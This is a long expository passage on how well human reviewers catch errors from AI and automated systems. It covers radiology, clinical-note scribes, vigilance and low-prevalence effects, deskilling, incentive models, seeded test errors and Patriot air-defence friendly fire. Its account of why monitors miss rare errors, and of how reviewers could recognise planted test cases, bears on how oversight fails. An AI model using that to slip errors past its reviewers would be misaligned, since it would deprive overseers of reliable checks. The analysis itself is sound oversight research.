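### Wrong advice about images

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, they chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right in 19.8 percent of cases, moderately experienced readers in 24.8 percent and very experienced readers in 45.5 percent, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence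 Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

Later studies mostly show that inexperienced readers are easy to mislead, but their results for experts conflict. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with AI marks and once without, so each reader's unaided reading served as the baseline. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless features that look like aneurysms.

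| Reader's experience | Called the scan unremarkable without AI | Called it unremarkable despite a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false marks had no visible effect on the experts in this table, but there were only three of them, and they too were suspicious of more than a third of these harmless scans, with or without AI. The inexperienced readers were suspicious in 77 percent of readings with AI and 37 percent without it, so testing them only with AI would have overstated how often the false marks misled them.

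*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

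When the AI's estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose correctly in 45.3 percent of cases, compared with 77.3 percent when it was accurate. Their accuracy fell most, from 92 to 48 percent, when the patient had cancer and the AI put the risk too low. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 89.3 percent of cases with wrong estimates and 90.7 percent with accurate ones.

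The task probably explains much of why residents near the end of their training appeared twice as good at resisting wrong advice as very experienced radiologists. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, so the residents didn't have to spot a faint shadow on an image while a computer suggested something else. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the appropriate ones. About half of all the estimates were wrong, and readers who see that many errors will soon stop believing the estimates. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

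Warnings don't reliably produce this scepticism. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions experiments with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice after being told that the system was unreliable. AI can also change a reader's confidence without changing her answer. Residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes kept their category for a mammogram and changed only their confidence in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If an auditor becomes more confident because she trusts the AI, her review adds little to the AI's result.

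Electrocardiogram machines print an automatic diagnosis next to the heart tracing, and they sometimes report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who don't have it. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of patient care in which clinicians accepted a quarter of these wrong diagnoses, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. That puts sensitivity at about 75 percent, well above most of the figures for images. Clinicians can check the diagnosis against the tracing on the same sheet of paper, and doctors learn to expect this error.

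Radiologists can still perform better overall with AI support. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Their sensitivity was 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading, and specificity was the same in both groups.

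Those numbers matter to a screening programme, but they do not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because the AI was right in most of the cases they cover. Suppose an AI system marks 85 of 100 cancers, and radiologists confirm 80 of those and find 3 of the 15 it missed. The team's sensitivity is 83 percent, but the radiologists catch only 20 percent of the AI's misses. A hospital can accept that for ordinary errors as long as the AI is usually right, but a control plan exists for the cases in which the AI is wrong.

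### Errors in clinical notes

*For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. If doctors had done that review alone, they would have caught close to 90 percent of the errors.

The physicians had help from professional transcriptionists. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes dictated by 144 physicians at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with a careful transcript they made from the recording.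 They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care. The 63.6 and 7.8 percent are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
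| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91 percent of the significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of those that remained. These are net figures because Zhou and colleagues counted the errors present at each stage, so a physician who fixed three errors and introduced one would appear to have fixed two.

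The physicians removed 49 percent of the significant errors, which is better than it may sound, because a professional had already missed these errors and they were probably harder than average to notice. The physicians removed only 29 percent of all errors, so they seem to have concentrated on the significant ones. They had also dictated the notes themselves and knew what the text was supposed to contain, an advantage that an auditor of an AI system would lack.

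Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, she left a conspicuous row of question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the 217 signed notes still had them. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, but nobody measured how long the physicians spent reading them.

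The transcriptionists' 91 percent is the best result in any of these studies, and their working conditions help explain it. Correcting text was their whole job, and they could check the software's text against the recording rather than against their idea of what a note should contain. They also knew they would find errors, with an average of 38 per note, and many were easy to spot, such as "cereal" for "serial". Even so, perfect detection seems out of reach. When Zhou and colleagues had two people independently mark the errors in a sample of notes, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one person marked were trivial.

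Newer tools, often called AI scribes, record the whole consultation and have a language model write the note. The clinician usually reviews the note without a transcriptionist checking it first. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A language model's mistakes also look different from a speech recogniser's, because the text around them is fluent rather than garbled.

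### Why omissions are harder to notice

AI scribes err by adding things that nobody said and by leaving out things that matter. O'Kane and colleagues report additions in 1.47 percent of note sentences and omissions in 3.45 percent of transcript sentences. Additions were more often dangerous, with 44 percent serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 percent of omissions. The rates of serious error are therefore similar, at about 0.6 percent of note sentences for additions and about 0.6 percent of transcript sentences for omissions.

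A reviewer can check a statement in a note, such as that the patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug, by looking it up. To find an omission, she has to work out what the note should contain, from memory or from the original conversation, and compare that with the page. The work depends on the length of the source rather than the length of the note. A doctor with four and a half minutes can read a one-page draft, but she can't replay a fifteen-minute consultation.

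An omission may be hard to notice because the remaining text can still look normal. In one note that Zhou and colleagues studied, a physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician corrected the error. A dose every four hours for pain is a normal instruction, but it could give the patient more opioid than the doctor intended.

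Researchers have measured the gap between detecting wrong statements and detecting omissions more cleanly in software than in people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well language models find errors in clinical texts. The best-performing set-up detected 51.3 percent of texts with one wrong statement, with false alarms on 10 percent of the sound texts. It detected 8.3 percent of notes with something left out, with false alarms on 6.5 percent, which is barely better than flagging notes at random. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of texts were different. People may do better than software, because an experienced doctor expects certain facts in a note and may notice when one is missing. If a hospital used such software to choose which notes its doctors audit, most notes with omissions would never reach a doctor. The audits would cover omissions least,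 although these are also the errors that doctors find hardest to see.

There is limited evidence from clinicians themselves that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. In Zhou and colleagues' data, physicians removed 61 percent of the nonsensical substitutions that transcriptionists had left in, but only 24 percent of the missing words. That fits the argument, but they also removed just 18 percent of the words that the software or the transcriptionist had wrongly added, so how obvious an error is may matter more than whether it is an addition or an omission. Biro and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this. Five of its 20 physicians caught the overlooked ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught the typo in a drug name, which was visible on the screen.

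### The catch rates side by side

For the diagnostic and imaging tasks, the last column gives the share of cases in which clinicians reached the right answer despite wrong advice. For dictated notes, it gives the net share of errors removed. A dash means the task had no known time limit.

| Task and reviewers | Time | Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients, 20 primary care physicians | – | Drug name, outdated advice, two overlooked emergencies | about 33% |
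| Diagnosing written cases, 22 AI-trained physicians | 75 minutes for six cases | Wrong recommendation | 54–62% (estimate) |
| Classifying mammograms, 27 radiologists | – | Wrong category | 20–46%, rising with experience |
| Managing breast cases described in text, 20 residents | – | Wrong risk estimate | 45% early-stage, 89% advanced |
| Looking for brain aneurysms, nine readers | – | False finding | 23–63%, rising with experience |
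| Reading electrocardiograms, clinicians | Ordinary work | False diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | about 75% |
| Signing their own dictated notes, 144 physicians | Ordinary work | Significant errors left by a transcriptionist | about 49% |
| Correcting dictated notes, transcriptionists | Ordinary work | Significant speech-recognition errors | about 91% |

The rows measure different things, so the average of the last column, somewhere around a half, can't be used as a clinician's sensitivity to AI errors. A radiologist can reach the right answer without recognising that the AI was wrong, or give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the AI, while a physician who edits a reply either removes the error or sends it.

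In most of the experiments, the researchers also decided how hard the errors would be to catch and how often they would occur. Biro and colleagues could have raised or lowered their 33 percent by planting a more obvious or a subtler mistake. An average over these studies would reflect the mix of errors that researchers tested, but a hospital's AI system will produce its own mix. An average can mislead even within one study. When the AI was wrong, the residents who managed the breast cases were right 67 percent of the time overall, but the rate was 45 percent for the early-stage group and 89 percent for the advanced group.

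Clinicians also don't fully agree on which errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI-generated medical answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, whether each error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers, and they agreed on 69.2 percent. They mostly agreed about wrong doses but disagreed more about answers that were overconfident, cited made-up evidence, suggested extra diagnoses or sent patients to urgent care needlessly. A reviewer's measured sensitivity depends on which errors are counted. If she corrects 5 of 10 planted errors, her sensitivity is 50 percent, but if a panel decides that only 7 of the errors mattered, including her 5, it is 71 percent.

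## Can reviewers stay attentive when almost everything they check is correct?

In the experiments on AI errors, clinicians saw far more mistakes than a working system would produce. If only one order in 1,000 is harmful, a doctor who audits 30 randomly chosen orders a day will see a harmful one about once every 33 working days. She has to recognise it after approving hundreds of sound orders, so studies with frequent errors may overestimate how often she would catch it.

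### Attention within a session

People get worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour.

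Operators who watch a live display do similar work, because a signal they overlook may be gone a moment later. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening is different, because the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A drafted order also stays on the screen, so a lapse of a few seconds matters less for a doctor than for an operator. The doctor can still approve the order too soon, and may do so more often late in a shift. The nurses in Philadelphia responded to alarms more slowly as their shifts went on, but slower responses to alarms are weak evidence about how well someone would judge a dose.

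### Missing what is seldom there

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Several later experiments replicated the effect.

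In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They chose 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half with cancer and half without, and added them over nine months to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large teaching hospital. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. About 0.3 percent of screening mammograms show cancer, and the planted cases raised that to about 1 percent. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours.

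| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers that radiologists missed at work were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would make the true effect of rarity larger than it looks. But a radiologist at work may also face interruptions and a queue of other cases, and the study can't separate their effects from the effect of rarity. The 30 percent figure is also based on only 50 cancers, so chance alone leaves a range of about 19 to 44 percent.

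A reviewer may miss more cases because she wants stronger evidence before flagging anything, or because she has become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. The first change is easier to reverse, since a hospital could ask her to flag more freely and accept more false alarms. Laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues supports the first explanation. They found that the rarity of disease did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases across all flagging thresholds. Their later analysis showed a change in readers' confidence that fits a shift in threshold.

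The mammography results fit this explanation only partly. The standard model of such decisions assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for cases with and without cancer. Under that model, a threshold change that cut false alarms from 27 to 20 percent would raise misses from 12 to about 17 percent, but the radiologists missed 30 percent. They may have been worse at telling the two kinds of case apart at work, although the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and could be larger or smaller than it appears.

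Psychologists also disagree about why people miss rare targets in a visual search. People may stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, or they may get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it by mistake. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of the effect to wandering attention, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that early stopping is responsible when displays are moving. If reviewers stop too soon, a hospital could require certain checks before approval, but reviewers whose minds wander might complete those checks without taking in what they read.

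Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Giving people live feedback on which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not solve the problem, nor did making them wait before answering. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Asking them to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but this produces a suspect in every display, and the misses returned when people had to decide whether their suspect was a real target.

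These figures all come from visual search, and we can't assume they apply to checking an order, which involves reading and comparing facts. But if rarity reduced an auditor's sensitivity in the same proportion as the radiologists' (from 88 to 70 percent), an auditor who caught 60 percent of errors when they were frequent would catch about 48 percent when they were rare.

### Losing practice over months

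A reviewer can also come to trust a reliable system and monitor it less, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine instruments. People with these other tasks to do noticed fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. There was no such effect when monitoring was their only job. The experiment lasted only hours, so complacency can set in quickly, particularly in someone like a ward doctor who audits orders between other duties.

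Months of working with AI may also affect how well clinicians perform without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

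A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the patients, or something else, changed during those months. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, adds that other researchers have published letters disputing the study's causal interpretation, and that the journal issued a correction restoring a variable missing from the analysis.

A Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

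| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians is consistent with a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the endoscopists estimated polyp size by eye. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss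 may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was helping them, so the Polish drop could reflect a habit of looking less rather than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

A temporary loss of skill would still matter to a safety plan, because auditors would work alongside the AI system the whole time. A doctor who only approves drafted orders also gets less practice than an endoscopist using AI, who still carries out the whole examination.

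Bauer uses a simple model, credited to Singh and colleagues, to ask how much practice would be enough:

*h = γ / (φπ + γ)*

Here *h* is the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant. The AI system's failure rate is *π*, *φ* is the rate at which people gain skill from working on its failures, and *γ* is the rate at which skill erodes when they leave cases to the AI. Skill holds steady when the gain, *φπh*, equals the loss, *γ(1 − h)*, and solving for *h* gives the formula.

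For radiology, Bauer sets *π* at 0.10, *φ* at 0.40 and *γ* at 0.45. With these values, radiologists would have to read about 92 percent of cases themselves (0.45/0.49) to stay good enough to catch the AI's mistakes on the rest. If the AI failed in 1 percent of cases instead of 10, they would have to read 99 percent, because they would have fewer failures to learn from.

The 92 percent comes from a model whose values Bauer chose as plausible rather than estimating them from data on radiologists' skill. The result also depends on assuming that people learn only from the AI's failures, but a radiologist presumably learns something from a case that the AI got right. In Bauer's version where checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the requirement drops to 67 percent. Slower erosion would also lower it, and the original formula gives 56 percent with *γ* at 0.05.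 The Norwegian results are compatible with slow erosion, so the 92 percent is no basis for a staffing rule.

### Why vigilance becomes expensive to motivate

Careful checking takes effort, and a reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to make that effort. As AI errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay people more to keep looking for them, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may then rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

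Yin, Su and Li (2026) model this problem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI system's output is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe and which has disutility *c(e)* for her. If the output is wrong, she corrects it with probability *q(e)*, her sensitivity. The final output is therefore correct with probability *1 − p(1 − q(e))*.

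Suppose a hospital pays her an amount *R* for each order that turns out correct. More effort makes a correct order more likely only if the AI system was wrong to begin with, so the benefit of effort to her is proportional to *p*. She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns:

*R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)*

Here *q′* and *c′* are the rates at which *q* and *c* rise with effort. If *p* halves, *R* has to double to keep effort the same. Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must be at least *C/p*, where the constant *C* depends on how much effort the employer wants.

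They illustrate their model with *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e²/2*. If the units are euros and the hospital wants a sensitivity of 60 percent, the reviewer's effort on each order costs her the equivalent of 18 cents. The hospital must pay her €12 for each correct order when one order in 20 is wrong, and €600 when one in 1,000 is wrong. In the second case, nearly all of the pay is for orders that the AI system got right without her, and she would collect 99.9 percent of the maximum without reading any of them.

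No hospital pays doctors this way, so the assumptions behind the result matter. Yin and colleagues assume that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort, knows *p*, and never makes a correct output wrong. The *C/p* result also requires that pay rises linearly with accuracy and that reviewers are risk-neutral, meaning they value a certain €10 as much as a one-in-ten chance of €100. For any other pay rule based on accuracy, Yin and colleagues prove a weaker bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. With risk-neutral reviewers, this bound rises only about 2.3-fold as errors fall from one in 20 outputs to one in 1,000, compared with 50-fold for linear pay.

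Their proof of the weaker bound requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. A hospital that knows *p* could adjust the rule to keep the cost down. In the same example, it could pay a bonus of about €895 for every batch of 1,000 orders that contains no remaining error. The reviewer would lose the whole bonus if she missed one error, so she would have a reason to check every order, and the expected cost would be about 60 cents an order. But someone would have to determine reliably whether all 1,000 orders were correct, and a hospital that could do that would have little need for the reviewer.

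### Do duty and liability solve the problem?

Wharton states that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Going by the model, this depends on what the norm is about. If a doctor cares about preventing harm to patients, her motive shrinks as *p* falls, just as a reward does, because each audit is less likely to prevent harm. Her concern may be strong enough to keep her attentive at one error in 1,000, though perhaps not at one in a million. If she believes that she should check every order properly whatever the outcome, her motive doesn't depend on *p*.

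Laboratory results suggest that motivation affects how many rare targets people miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* makes a similar claim about people's own interest in the task. But the radiologists who missed 30 percent of the planted cancers believed they were examining real patients, so they presumably cared about the result. A sense of duty may get a doctor to read each order without ensuring that she notices the errors in it.

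The model doesn't allow negative pay, so liability would change the result. Suppose the hospital charges the reviewer for each error she misses instead of rewarding her for correct orders. The penalty needed for the same 60 percent sensitivity is €12 when one order in 20 is wrong and €600 when one in 1,000 is. In both cases she pays an average of only 24 cents an order, because she is rarely charged. A malpractice claim can cost far more than €600, so liability could in theory keep reviewers careful even when errors are quite rare.

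A missed error may harm nobody, or nobody may trace the harm to the reviewer. If only one missed error in 50 led to a penalty, that penalty would have to be €30,000 to keep reviewers attentive. Insurance weakens the incentive further. For Britain's National Health Service, Bauer assumes that pooled indemnity covers more than 90 percent of a provider's exposure. Liability can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors, as with the endocrinologist who found it safer to accept a false cancer warning than to override it.

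Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people divide limited capacity among projects and put less effort into each one as their opinion of the AI rises. A better AI improves the combined result if people judge its ability correctly, but if they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. A hospital could reduce this problem by showing reviewers the AI's true error rate. That would not help the reviewer in Yin and colleagues' model, who already knows the error rate and neglects her checks because of it.

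### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer create some errors itself. A seeded test case is a case with a known error, placed among real ones to measure or sustain reviewers' attention. Each case has a probability *ρ* (rho) of being a seeded one, and the reviewer receives a bonus *b* if she corrects it. With risk-neutral reviewers, she now chooses her effort so that

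*ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)*

The AI system's error rate no longer appears in the equation. In the example, effort equals the share of cases seeded with planted errors (*ρ*) times the payment for each one the reviewer catches (*b*), so the hospital can get 60 percent sensitivity by seeding 5 percent of cases and paying €12 per catch.

| Pay scheme for 60% sensitivity | Expected cost per order, 1 in 20 wrong | Expected cost per order, 1 in 1,000 wrong |
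|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct order | €11.76 | €599.76 |
| Bonus for an error-free batch of 20 or 1,000 orders | €0.59 | €0.60 |
| Bonus for planted errors caught | €0.36 | €0.36 |

The last row leaves out her basic salary and the cost of producing the planted cases. It also assumes that she can't tell planted cases from real ones before checking them. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If she thinks an ordinary order has a 4 percent chance of being planted when the true rate is 5 percent, her effort falls by a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48. If she can recognize every planted case before checking it, she has no financial reason to check the others.

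They suggest two sources of planted errors. An employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that someone has already caught. These look authentic, but there may be few of them, and they exclude the kinds of error that nobody has caught.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers whose behavior followed the model, so their experiments can't establish that real reviewers would respond to the bonus that way. In the simulations, an employer who used people to label survey and protein data needed about 70 to 80 percent less money for equally precise results.

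### What planted targets do for attention

Many countries already require airports to test security screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. The main purposes are training and monitoring. Airports track each screener's results, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to attend remedial training. Becker and colleagues think the planted images themselves may help screeners find real threats, but do not treat this as established.

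Their own experiments support that possibility under simpler conditions. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback to 250 real ones, 10 percent of which contained a T. About half of the students saw the added displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, the added displays were scattered throughout and all contained a T. Both versions increased the share of Ts that students found in the real displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent. The students also took longer to decide that a display had no T, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

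In later experiments in the series, people looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted targets were that letter. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar-looking items without making them inspect more of the display. Similarly, planting wrong doses might make a doctor better at noticing wrong doses but do little to help her notice a missing drug. An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with images of luggage is somewhat more encouraging, because planted knives and guns helped people find different knives and guns.

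How often targets are planted also matters. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. In the scattered version of their first experiment, the 50 planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. The 100 planted mammograms raised the share of cancers only from 0.3 to 1 percent, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of them. Planting targets at a low rate can measure a reviewer's sensitivity but may do little to improve it.

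Seeding only a few cases can still provide a financial incentive if the bonus is large. In the model, a €60 bonus with 1 percent of cases seeded gives the reviewer the same incentive as a €12 bonus with 5 percent seeded. A hospital would probably need to seed far more cases to make errors seem common, which would leave fewer audits for real orders. If 5 of a doctor's 30 daily audits are planted cases, only 25 are real. Her sensitivity then has to rise by a fifth, for instance from 70 to 84 percent, before the hospital catches more harmful orders than it did without seeding.

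### Planting false orders on a working ward

If a doctor misses a planted overdose and approves it, something else has to stop it from reaching a patient. Airport screening avoids this problem because the projected gun is only an image. Evans and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem with their mammograms. They gave each planted case a fictitious name and number with a suitable history, and blocked it from any official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. Evans and colleagues describe the process as challenging, even though the radiologists were reading images hours or days after the examination, with no patient waiting.

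Orders on a ward take effect sooner and involve more people. A pharmacist might start preparing the drug, a nurse might see the order in the patient's chart, or other software might use it to calculate the next dose. To test reviewers with planted orders, the hospital would need to block each one even if the reviewer approves it, and keep it out of the real record. If the block failed once, the test could injure someone.

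Using invented patients would reduce the danger but make the test easier to recognise. Radiologists reading screening images usually don't know the patients, but a ward doctor does, so she would notice an order for an unfamiliar name. Her results on planted cases would then overstate how carefully she checks the rest. Reviewers outside the ward, who don't know the patients, would be easier to test, but they lack the first-hand knowledge that makes a treating doctor valuable as an auditor.

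Frequent tests could also change how staff respond to real errors. Suppose 5 percent of orders are harmful ones the hospital has planted as tests, and the AI system produces one harmful order in 1,000. About 50 of every 51 harmful-looking orders would then be tests. A doctor who knows this has good reason to flag such an order but little reason to telephone the ward urgently. If the order is real and a nurse is already drawing up the drug, flagging it may not be enough. A hospital that plants many tests would therefore have to make sure that a flag alone stops the order at once.

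## How well do operators in command centres check automated systems?

Air-defence crews have checked automated systems since the 1980s, long before hospitals had AI-drafted orders to check. These crews may catch more errors than clinicians do, because they train for the job and do little else while on duty, but armed forces publish few figures that could confirm this. Most of the evidence comes from accident inquiries, laboratory experiments and workload studies.

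Operators usually work under supervisory control, in which a person sets an automated system's goals, watches it work and steps in if something goes wrong. In an air-defence battery, radar tracks each object and software classifies it, for instance as a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. The operator has to notice and correct any wrong classification before the system fires.

War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* calls it unrealistic to expect an operator to watch passively for hours and then suddenly identify a fault and take control. Attention fades, and the operator also has to work out what the automation is doing before she can correct it, which a person doing the task by hand would already know.

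### Approval and veto

An automated system can wait for the operator's approval before it acts, or act unless the operator stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared two American systems that can work either way, the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system and the Navy's Aegis shipboard combat system. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person has to order each launch. In its automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person halts the engagement. Aegis has similar settings.

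The two designs differ most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose the software recommends 100 engagements in an hour and she can check only 40. If each engagement needs her approval, the other 60 don't happen, and some real threats may get through. If the system acts unless she vetoes it, the other 60 go ahead unchecked.

A veto is useful only if the operator can reach a judgement before the system acts. If the software gives 20 seconds' warning, and she needs 5 seconds to notice the message, 25 to compare the object with other information and 2 to press the button, she is 12 seconds too late. She could press the button sooner, but she would be guessing. In the formula for the share of harmful actions stopped, the probability that the reviewer can still act would be close to zero, however good her judgement.

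Requiring operators to approve recommendations doesn't guarantee that they check them. If an operator approves every recommendation out of habit, a semi-automatic system works like an automatic one with a short delay.

Armed forces accept automatic modes because waiting can also kill people. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. They estimate that not firing at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures were 1,000 and 10, a crew that wanted to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever the chance that the object was a missile exceeded about 1 percent, and so would accept many mistaken shots for each missile it stopped.

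### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own coalition, killing three airmen. The batteries had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the incidents and found, among other weaknesses, that the equipment for identifying friend or foe had performed very poorly. This equipment sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. Exercises had already revealed the problem. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), past tests in the region had also positively identified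 too few aircraft.

Patriot batteries were poorly connected to other radars and command posts, so a crew could have little information beyond its own screen. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

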